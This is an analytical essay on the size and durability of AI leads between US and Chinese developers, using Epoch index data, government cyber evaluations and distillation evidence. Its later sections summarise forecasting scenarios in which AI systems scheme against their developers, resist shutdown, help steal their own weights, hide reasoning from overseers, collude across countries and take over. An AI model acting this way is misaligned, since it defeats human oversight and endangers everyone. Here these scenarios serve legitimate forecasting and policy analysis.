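Critics doubt that AI will spread so slowly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes that advanced AI will be adopted slowly and that there are strict limits on the speed of progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies. In the roundtable on Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding doesn't address this question in the response.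 A factory owner in 1900 had to find and train electricians, but a future company may be able to have AI systems install the software and reorganise the work. The company would still need permission from regulators and, in many cases, new machines.

### China's bet on adoption and cost

Several analyses from 2026 argue that China is already competing on adoption more than on having the best model. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the Chinese company Alibaba, which plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. The United States would have a decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered, but Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry put more effort into making models efficient, getting people to use them,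 and building them into physical products. Kyle Chan made this argument in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* and repeated it in April in written testimony to a US House committee. Chan attributes the strategy partly to constraints on China's AI industry, so Chinese companies might choose a different one if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

The strategy is also a hedge in case frontier models disappoint. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a Chinese belief that models tailored to particular industries will pay off sooner than frontier models, with less risk of a financial bubble. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open models and manufacturing strengthen each other, because cheap models make it easier to use AI in factories,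 logistics and robotics.

These analyses are better evidence of China's priorities than of its success. Ding himself concluded in 2024 that the United States was better placed to spread AI through its economy, because it had a broader base of people with the right skills. If he is right, the United States leads in both models and adoption, and his theory gives American policymakers little reason to worry about China's strategy. But if China adopts AI faster, the United States could keep the best models and still lose economic ground.

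### Acting before the technology spreads

The case for slow diffusion is strongest for economic power, which depends on millions of businesses changing how they work. Some other routes to power need far fewer users. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a system that disables foreign armed forces by hacking. Only one government would need to use it, and it would require no new factories. A company that uses its own models for AI research also avoids most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since it doesn't have to sell a product or persuade another organisation to change.

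A leader could therefore act while the rest of the economy was still learning to use much weaker systems. Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because they concern national productivity over decades. His theory also doesn't cover a group that uses AI to seize control of its own government. Such a group would need to defeat particular institutions or get them to cooperate, which doesn't depend on high productivity across the country.

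In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate their argument about jobs, which depends on how quickly AI spreads, from their argument about misuse, which depends on how well society can defend itself. They want governments to invest in many layers of protection instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. These defences would make a sudden attack less likely to succeed, even if the attacker owned the best model. But they have to be in place before the attack, and it is hard to prepare for the abilities of a model that only its developer has seen.

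## How large the leads are now

On public tests in the summer of 2026, the best American models were between four and seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the two leading American companies were roughly level. These estimates come mostly from the Epoch Capabilities Index. On other measures, the American lead over China looks from negligible to enormous.

### From test scores to months

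A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. No single benchmark can track AI for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch therefore fits one statistical model to the results of many benchmarks. Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

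An AI model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. More capable models score higher, and the steepness (a) determines how quickly scores rise. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. This lets it compare two models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other results connect them.

Epoch AI chose the units arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch's data from September 2026. The best models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. A seven-month lag therefore means a gap of about 8 points now, up from about 3.5 at the old pace.

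To turn a follower's score into a lag, Epoch looks up when the leader last had a similar score.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI made this comparison for each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. American developers built every model at the frontier in those years. The best Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, and the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

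Applying the same rule to Epoch's September 2026 scores extends the comparison into 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 September | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the lag fell from seven months to just over four. By September it had grown back to almost six. The gap in points hadn't changed, because neither country's companies had released a better model since July. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends a good deal on the day it is measured.

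The measured lag also depends on how the follower is matched with the leader's past models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to do this. Kimi K3's score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Counting from the weaker model gives a lag of 5.3 months at Kimi K3's release, which is an overestimate, and counting from the stronger one gives 4.4 months, which is an underestimate. Scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines. Epoch's trend line for the frontier reached Kimi K3's score in about the second week of February, which makes the lag 5.1 months.

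Press reports from outside Epoch give a wider range of estimates. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. At the high end, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation held Chinese developers back. Under Epoch's rule, the lag would reach nine months in early December if no Chinese developer had improved on Kimi K3 since July. Nine months therefore looks more like a bad case for China than a typical one.

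### Why 8 points came out as four months

Epoch's two figures for open-weight models seem inconsistent. From January to May 2026, these models were on average 8 points and four months behind, but at 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decided that an open model had caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times, each time with a different random sample of the benchmark results. An open model counted as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it could count as level even if it was probably worse. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in May, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the earlier leader's, the average lag rose from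 four months to six.

The remaining month may come from the frontier's recent pace. The best score rose by 11.7 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That is 16 or 17 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes just under six months. This part of the explanation is less certain, because Epoch's scores change as new test results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in Epoch's May data and 161.7 in September, and on the May figure the pace was only 13 points a year. The 8-point gap is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

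Six months is probably the better estimate of how far behind open models were in early 2026, and four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data. Dividing 8 points by four months also overstates the frontier's pace, giving 2 points a month when it was gaining between 1.1 and 1.4.

Epoch's lenient rule makes it easier for a model to count as having caught up if it has been run on fewer tests, because its score is then less certain.

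From the start of 2023 to October 2025, Epoch put the average lag of open models at three months, but Chinese models lagged by seven months over almost the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. The choice of rule may also help explain this difference. Another reason is that some of the best open models were American. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o from two months earlier.

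### Why a 3% gap can be five months

Many reports give the American lead over China as a percentage. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a lead of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, which used a leaderboard where users vote on models' answers. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the gap had reached a new low of around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Stanford and Bloomberg figures come from different comparisons, so they don't show that the lead doubled between April and June.

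Expressing a lead as a percentage is especially misleading on a preference leaderboard. The ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the differences between players matter. Suppose the leader is rated 1,500 and the follower about 1,460, which is 2.7% lower. The leader should then win about 56% of the votes. If the scale had started 1,000 points lower, the ratings would be 500 and 460, and the gap would be 8%, but the leader would still win about 56% of the votes.

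How far Kimi K3 trails the leading models depends heavily on the measure. In July 2026 it scored 3% lower than the leading model, Claude Fable 5, on Epoch's index, and was four or five months behind. On a hacking benchmark that American and British officials ran that month, it scored less than half the average of the top American models.

The lag is the most useful of these for judging whether a lead could become lasting power, because it can be compared directly with the conversion time.

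### Government tests of Chinese models

Government evaluators can run private tests that developers haven't been able to train their models on. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It judged the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, but still behind the leading American models.

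Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with closed models that performed about as well, and compares their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind.

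AISI gave every model the same number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), not the same budget. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro didn't get as far per attempt, but on tasks it sometimes completes, it would look much closer to the frontier if the models were compared at equal cost.

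The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together and found a much larger gap in scores. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that the top American models averaged 76%. Those models achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 never achieved it.

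On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would refuse more of these tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

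These results are compatible with a lag of four to seven months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With that lag, open models would match them between August and November, and an open model released in July would still be well behind.

When a leader makes a jump like this, the gap in scores widens immediately. But it takes months to find out whether the lag has grown too, because that depends on when followers reach the new level. AISI cautions that the short lag behind the February 2026 models doesn't show that open developers will match the April models as quickly.

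### The lead of one American company over another

The American lead depended on two companies in Epoch's September data, which predate the autumn's new releases.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
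| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |

Anthropic led OpenAI by about three weeks of progress. Each score was uncertain by several points, so nobody could tell from this index which company was really ahead. Google was almost six months behind by Epoch's rule, and level with Moonshot. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the United States would have had no measurable lead over China.

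Google's position could change quickly, though. Its best score came from its cheaper Flash series. In February, its larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had been less than 2 points behind the leader.

First place changed hands nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every three months. Anthropic or Google overtook OpenAI five times, and OpenAI regained the lead the first four times, after 16 to 84 days. Claude Fable 5 had led for 84 days when the data ended. Some of these changes may not have been real, since the new leader was sometimes ahead by less than a point.

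The largest jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models scored 6.6 points more than the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning was the most important new method of the period, so it is a useful test of how long a breakthrough keeps a developer ahead. China's DeepSeek passed those first models after just over four months, but by then OpenAI had released a better one. OpenAI stayed in first place for six and a half months in total, until Google overtook it at the end of March 2025.

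More competitors are also now close behind the leaders. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations on the preference leaderboard LM Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and its margin over the 50th fell by 66%. A company can fill several of the top places with its own models, so they also counted developers. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew to 2.4 times what it had been. Against a model 100 points behind, the leader should win about 64% of votes.

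They explain this with a game in which developers divide their spending among skills such as coding and mathematics to win as many comparisons as possible. If extra spending brings diminishing returns and a developer that is behind still has room to improve, the gaps shrink over time. The ratings fit this pattern. For each additional 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next models tended to gain 4.8 more points in that category. Developers still kept some of their strengths and weaknesses.

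Raman and colleagues don't claim to have shown that competition on leaderboards caused the crowding. Voting could explain part of it, because people may choose almost at random between two models that both answer an everyday question very well, even when one can do much harder work. Epoch's index includes harder tasks, and its lag for open models hasn't halved. It was three months on average before October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The crowding on LM Arena is therefore good evidence that ordinary users have more models of similar quality to choose from, but much weaker evidence that followers are catching up in AI research or hacking.

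### What public comparisons miss

Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap between closed and open models because they leave out unreleased ones. At the trend rate of progress, a company that holds back a model for four months, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, hides a gain of almost 5 points. If Moonshot released Kimi K3 as soon as it was ready, adding those points would nearly double the American lead over it.

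The problem is worse for comparisons between American companies. Five points is about six times the visible gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026. Either company could have been months ahead internally without this showing in the public scores. Outsiders can correct for this only afterwards, and only if the company discloses when it began using the model.

Public benchmark scores can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models with similar public scores, and Epoch thinks a plausible reason is that open-model developers tune more heavily to the public tests. If so, the true lag is longer than the measured one, though nobody has worked out by how much.

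An average also hides large differences between skills. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software with little supervision, but AISI found it four to seven months behind in hacking. So a developer could trail on the overall index and still lead in an ability that matters for gaining power, or the other way round.

The most important abilities may be those that require long stretches of independent work, and GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long network attack than on the short tasks. AISI regards this as weak evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it doesn't know enough about hacking or because it can't carry out a long plan. If the problem is carrying out long plans, open models are probably also further behind in AI research than their average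 scores suggest.

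## The leads that AGI scenarios assume

Forecasters write scenarios, which are detailed stories about how events might unfold, to think about a period when AI systems do nearly all AI research themselves. Benchmarks can't show how much a lead of a few months would matter then, because they compare models that still need people to direct much of their work. A scenario's writer has to assume how far ahead the leading project is, and much of the plot depends on that assumption.

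### Six months, then two

The best-known of these scenarios is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Its leading developer is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The other American companies are 3 to 9 months behind, and the main Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

The 3–9 month estimate is simply what the authors "imagine". The AI Futures Project gives a reason for DeepCent's lag. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of about the same ability. The project thought the real lag was longer, because OpenAI had probably had a similarly capable model some months before it launched o1. The six-month estimate is therefore a judgement based on one pair of models, with an allowance for work that outsiders couldn't see.

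In the scenario AI 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is an unreleased model that triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its methods. By August, the Chinese developer DeepCent is only two months behind. DeepCent is unlikely to get closer, because it has 10% of the world's AI computing power against OpenBrain's 20% and is improving about half as fast.

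Although the lag has shrunk, the capability gap has grown. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI systems make its methods improve 1.5 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. This multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August. At the 2026 speed, a six-month lag is worth about nine months of ordinary progress in methods. A two-month lag in the summer of 2027 is worth between 20 and 50 months. (The gap in overall progress is smaller, since the authors attribute about half of ordinary progress to extra computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up.)

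The American rivals fare worse than DeepCent because they haven't stolen from OpenBrain. In July 2027, they release models that are almost as capable as those OpenBrain had in January. They realise they can no longer compete and ask the government for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support.

### The vote to race or slow down

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, but the company's safety team has found signs that it is working against its developers and wants to stop using it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, so a pause could hand China the lead. A committee of company leaders and government officials decides by six votes to four, and *AI 2027* has one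 ending for each result.

If the committee votes to continue, DeepCent is three months behind by November, and China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" They treat the slightly longer lead as a reason why they don't need a deal, though a month earlier they had treated the shorter one as a reason why they couldn't stop. Despite this lead, the American and Chinese AI systems secretly reach an agreement, gain control of both countries' institutions, and kill almost everyone in 2030.

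If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and builds a model whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, but the new model at first speeds it up by a factor of only 20. By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead. It recovers because the President has used emergency powers to transfer to it most of the computing power of five other American companies. The transfer raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, which is five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI systems speed up research by a factor of 200 and DeepCent's by a factor of 150.

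In this ending, a very small group of humans stays in control. The AI Futures Project describes a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the President, that decides what the AI systems may do. The heads of the absorbed companies get seats on it in return for not resisting. By the early 2030s, most countries have joined a world government under obvious American control.

The pause uses up almost exactly OpenBrain's two-month lead. With a year's lead, the committee could have replaced Agent-4 and still been many months ahead, and the vote might not have been close. With no lead, any pause would have put the United States behind at once. A two-month lead makes slowing down frightening but possible, which suits a story with two endings. Aschenbrenner thought a lead that short would leave no room for safety work, and OpenBrain gets through its pause only by taking other companies'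 chips.

### Rivals one month behind

Some readers objected that no American company was likely to be so far ahead of the others. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms thought it badly wrong to put OpenBrain's competitors three or more months behind, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together. Harms accepted that there was a reason to expect wider gaps later, because a company with a better model can use it to build the next one. But Harms expected followers to keep benefiting from the leader's work, for instance when researchers changed jobs, published results or talked at parties.

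Kokotajlo replied that over the previous six months he had come to see the race as "more neck-and-neck than I realized" and had become less confident in this part of the scenario, though he still considered it a reasonable guess. He attributed the close race to OpenAI faltering, and expected that within a few years one company would again be a couple of months ahead.

The race is closer in a later AI Futures Project story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Steven, a researcher on an AI safety training programme, wrote it in collaboration with Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. At the start of 2027, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind OpenBrain. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2. The one-month gap is based on the race at the beginning of 2026, when several companies were competing for first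 place.

Because the companies are so close in capability, they compete for customers as well as in research, and they sell powerful models earlier than OpenBrain does in the original story. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The deaths draw the attention of the public and Congress before the most dangerous models exist.

OpenBrain's lead grows anyway, because the company lets its models reason in strings of numbers that people can't read, which is more efficient than reasoning in English. Elaris at first refuses to do this because it wants to be able to check its models' reasoning, and it falls behind even though it has more computing power. It catches up by merging with NeuroMorph and by receiving most of OpenBrain's chips after the government shuts down Agent-4.

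The shutdown briefly puts China ahead, since Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. No company or country wins outright. Agent-4 and a Chinese system have spread through the armed forces of many countries, and they bargain with Elaris's model, which actually serves its developers. The United States and its allies eventually lead a world government but get only a quarter of space's resources, while the two hostile AI systems get the rest.

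Steven draws three lessons about narrow races. Companies have less time for safety work. They release powerful models sooner, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice dangers and harder for one company to concentrate power. There are also more kinds of powerful AI system, which makes it more likely both that at least one is trustworthy and that at least one is not.

The story can't show how much of its ending is due to the shorter lead, because Steven also changed a second major assumption by having Agent-4 resist being shut down. He also made AI slightly easier to control and the American government somewhat more competent. These changes would affect the outcome even if OpenBrain were six months ahead. Kokotajlo liked the story but found the sequence of crises and treaties a bit too fast and too optimistic.

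### A small lead and months of sole control

The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out the group's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The group says superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this scenario if the American and Chinese governments did nothing.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of an unrestricted race to have much of a lead. But it also expects that, if the winner could control its AI systems, a tiny group or even one person would command the world's only superintelligent systems "for some months". These two expectations seem hard to reconcile.

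Both can be true because sole control lasts as long as the lag. Suppose the leader builds superintelligence on 1 June and its closest rival, three months behind, builds its own on 1 September. The leader has the only superintelligence for those three months. A three-month lead is small by the standards of most industries, and it would have made little difference in 2024, when both companies' models were far below human level. It matters in this example only because the leader's model can do things in June that the rival's can't.

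A three-month lead would be very small at an ordinary pace of progress. If methods were improving 25 times as fast, it would equal more than six years of ordinary progress.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that even a short lead could be dangerous when progress is very fast. He expects the takeoff to last about a year, too short for factories and laws to change much, so the first superintelligent systems would appear in an otherwise familiar world. He compares their owner to a country that has nuclear weapons and knows its enemy will have them next year. The owner would be tempted to use its advantage immediately. If China expected to be three months behind, it might consider attacking American data centres first, or the two countries might make a deal.

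Sole control for a few months would still have to be long enough to gain something lasting, and the group's own stories are less dramatic about this than its warning. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* suggests that a lead too short for conquest can still secure better terms in a negotiation. OpenBrain has a superintelligent system in April 2028, and DeepCent's is superhuman at everything by June. The American government has already decided to try to defeat China outright, but it can't build the robots and weapons it needs in those two months. The American AI system is stronger than the Chinese one, however, so it gets the larger share when the two negotiate, and the Chinese government falls two years later.

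*AI 2040* seems to assume quicker methods. It says that the superintelligent systems would offer their owners various options, some of which would in effect be taking over the world. Taking over one's own government might need fewer robots than defeating China. But if the closest rival were only three weeks behind, as OpenAI was behind Anthropic on Epoch's index in September, sole control of such systems would last three weeks. For it to last "some months", the lag would have to grow during the takeoff, or the leader would have to use its first weeks to hold the others back.

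Plan A would remove the lead. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that China has an extra reason to agree, since it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. But the United States would be giving up its lead, so the plan depends on persuading American leaders that the lead is too short, or too dangerous, to be worth keeping.

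### Scenarios that leave the size of the lead open

Anthropic's policy paper on 2028 describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead of China, and in the second, the two countries are close to parity. Anthropic blames today's small gap partly on distillation and the evasion of export controls, so the scenarios also serve as an argument for stopping both. The company would benefit commercially if the government did so.

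The larger lead, of 12 to 24 months, would be a big change. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, it would mean a gap of 14 to 28 points, compared with about 5 in September 2026. The longest lag Epoch found between 2023 and 2025 was 14 months.

RAND has described eight possible futures with AGI, which differ in how centralised its development is and in who gains from it. These futures are a useful correction to scenarios with only one or two serious competitors. If many companies and countries can build AGI, the leader's margin over second place is weak evidence of who will end up with power.

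*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, also describes eight possible worlds by combining the answers to three either-or questions. The questions are whether AI will continue towards superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. How easy copying is determines how long any lead lasts. In a world with superintelligence and easy copying, the first country to get there might lose its exclusive advantage within months. If copying were hard, that country could stay ahead for years with the same initial lead.

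| Scenario | Leader's margin | Where the margin comes from | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 3–9 months over US rivals; 6 over China, then 2–3 after the theft | Authors' judgement, partly from comparing R1 with o1 | AI systems |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same, until the pause reduces the lead over China to zero | As above | A committee of US executives and officials |
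| One-month rivals | 1 month over two US rivals; more than 6 over China before the theft | How the race looked in early 2026 | Three AI systems, one of them serving the US and its allies |
| *AI 2040*, without a deal | Small, but with some months of sole control | Authors' expectation | AI systems, or a tiny group of people |
| *AI 2040*, with Plan A | Almost none | Policy recommendation | Many companies and countries share the frontier |
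| Anthropic's *2028* | 12–24 months over China, or almost none | Two possible futures | The US is clearly ahead, or neither country is |

### How the numbers compare with 2026

*AI 2027*'s forecast of the Chinese lag has held up well so far. The scenario, published in April 2025, put the lag at about six months in mid-2026. On Epoch's index, it ranged from about four to seven months between May and September. But the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, so a forecast of no change would have been almost as accurate. The comparison is also imperfect, because the scenario allows for unreleased models and the index doesn't.

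Each scenario matches only part of the American race. Anthropic and OpenAI were three weeks apart in September, which is less than *AI 2027* assumed and about right for the later scenario. Google was almost six months behind, which fits *AI 2027* but not the later scenario, where three companies are a month apart. Kokotajlo predicted that one company would pull a couple of months ahead. Public scores don't show this so far, although he gave it a few years.

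In early 2026, open models were four to six months behind the frontier, much closer than Alexander expected. He wrote that they were a year or two behind and that the scenario assumed they would stay there. If the takeoff also lasted a year or two, open models would still be close to the level of 2025 models when the leading companies passed human level, and too weak to keep those companies in check. With a lag of four to six months, they would be well into a one-year takeoff when the leader finished, so the public might have a partial defence. But Alexander doubted that developers would keep releasing such models once they were good enough at hacking to frighten governments.

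All of these comparisons concern the early parts of the scenarios. The endings depend on the lags assumed after a major theft and during a takeoff, and no events so far could test those assumptions.

### What a story can test

Writing a scenario helps expose steps that don't fit together. Kokotajlo admits it was a flaw in *AI 2027* that Agent-4 didn't resist when the company shut it down, and Steven's version looks at what it might have done instead. An author who claims that a country could pause for three months and stay ahead has to explain how it got a three-month lead. In *AI 2027*, the lead comes from other companies' chips, and readers can examine and dispute that explanation.

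A consistent story can still be very unlikely, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen. Steven tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and finished with one much like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He couldn't tell whether this reflected something real about the world or a lack of imagination. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, uses its own AI scenarios to point out plausible paths and important decisions, and says they are not predictive.

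Hopes and forecasts can also be hard to separate in policy scenarios. The blogger Zvi lists and responds to this objection, among others, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The Plan A authors answer that they recommend the deal in the scenario and would expect the events that follow from it.

*AI 2027* came out after its team had run about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies, governments and AI systems. The AI Futures Project now runs exercises that begin at a point in the story when China has stolen a model and is close behind. No two have gone the same way. In some, the governments do little and power passes to the leading company. The AI systems obey humans in some exercises but not in others. The same starting lead can therefore result in very different outcomes, depending on what people decide and whether the AI systems are trustworthy.

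The outcome is just as sensitive to the speed of the takeoff. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, though *AI 2027* estimates that this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. With a two-month lag and a one-year takeoff, the follower is 83% of the way through when the leader finishes. With the same lag, the follower would be 97% of the way through a five-year takeoff but less than 20% of the way through a ten-week one.

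## Copying a leader's models through distillation and open release

In *AI 2027*, the main Chinese developer closes most of the gap by stealing a model. Real developers that trail the leader can also learn a great deal without theft, by reading what others publish, downloading open-weight models and training on answers from the leader's models.

### Why following is quicker than leading

Just knowing that something works saves a follower from spending money on ideas that don't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one developer makes a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too. After the release of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about it was public. Several companies also followed OpenAI's first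 reasoning model with their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

Published research also saves other developers work. Kyle Chan (2026) told the House committee that Chinese companies release detailed technical reports along with their models' weights. When DeepSeek found a way for models to relate the words in a text to each other with less computation, for example, Z.ai and other Chinese developers adopted it.

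With open weights, a newcomer can adapt a finished model instead of training one from scratch. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), thought many Chinese companies had needed only six months to get close to the best open models, and that some had begun building large models only after DeepSeek's success. But the best open models are months behind the best closed ones, so a newcomer still needs another way to close the remaining gap.

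The leader can use public knowledge too. Epoch AI points out that the largest companies still follow the academic literature and can study open models, so shared ideas don't necessarily shrink the gap. A follower that knows exactly what to do must still complete a new training run. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

Two measurements of how quickly open models catch up seem to conflict. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, found that with each generation, open models took half as long as before to match that generation's first closed model. Yet on Epoch's index, open models' lag behind the best closed model has not halved. The results may differ because SemiAnalysis measured how quickly others copy a breakthrough, and by then the leader usually has a better model.

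### What distillation transfers well and poorly

In distillation, developers train a weaker "student" model on the answers of a strong "teacher" model, so they don't need the teacher's weights. They can also have the teacher write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents on distillation. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. A team pays for each answer once and can reuse it to train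 later models.

The closest thing to a controlled test of distillation uses DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher and four smaller Qwen models as students. Epoch AI reports their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Active parameters are the weights a model uses at each step.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
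|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
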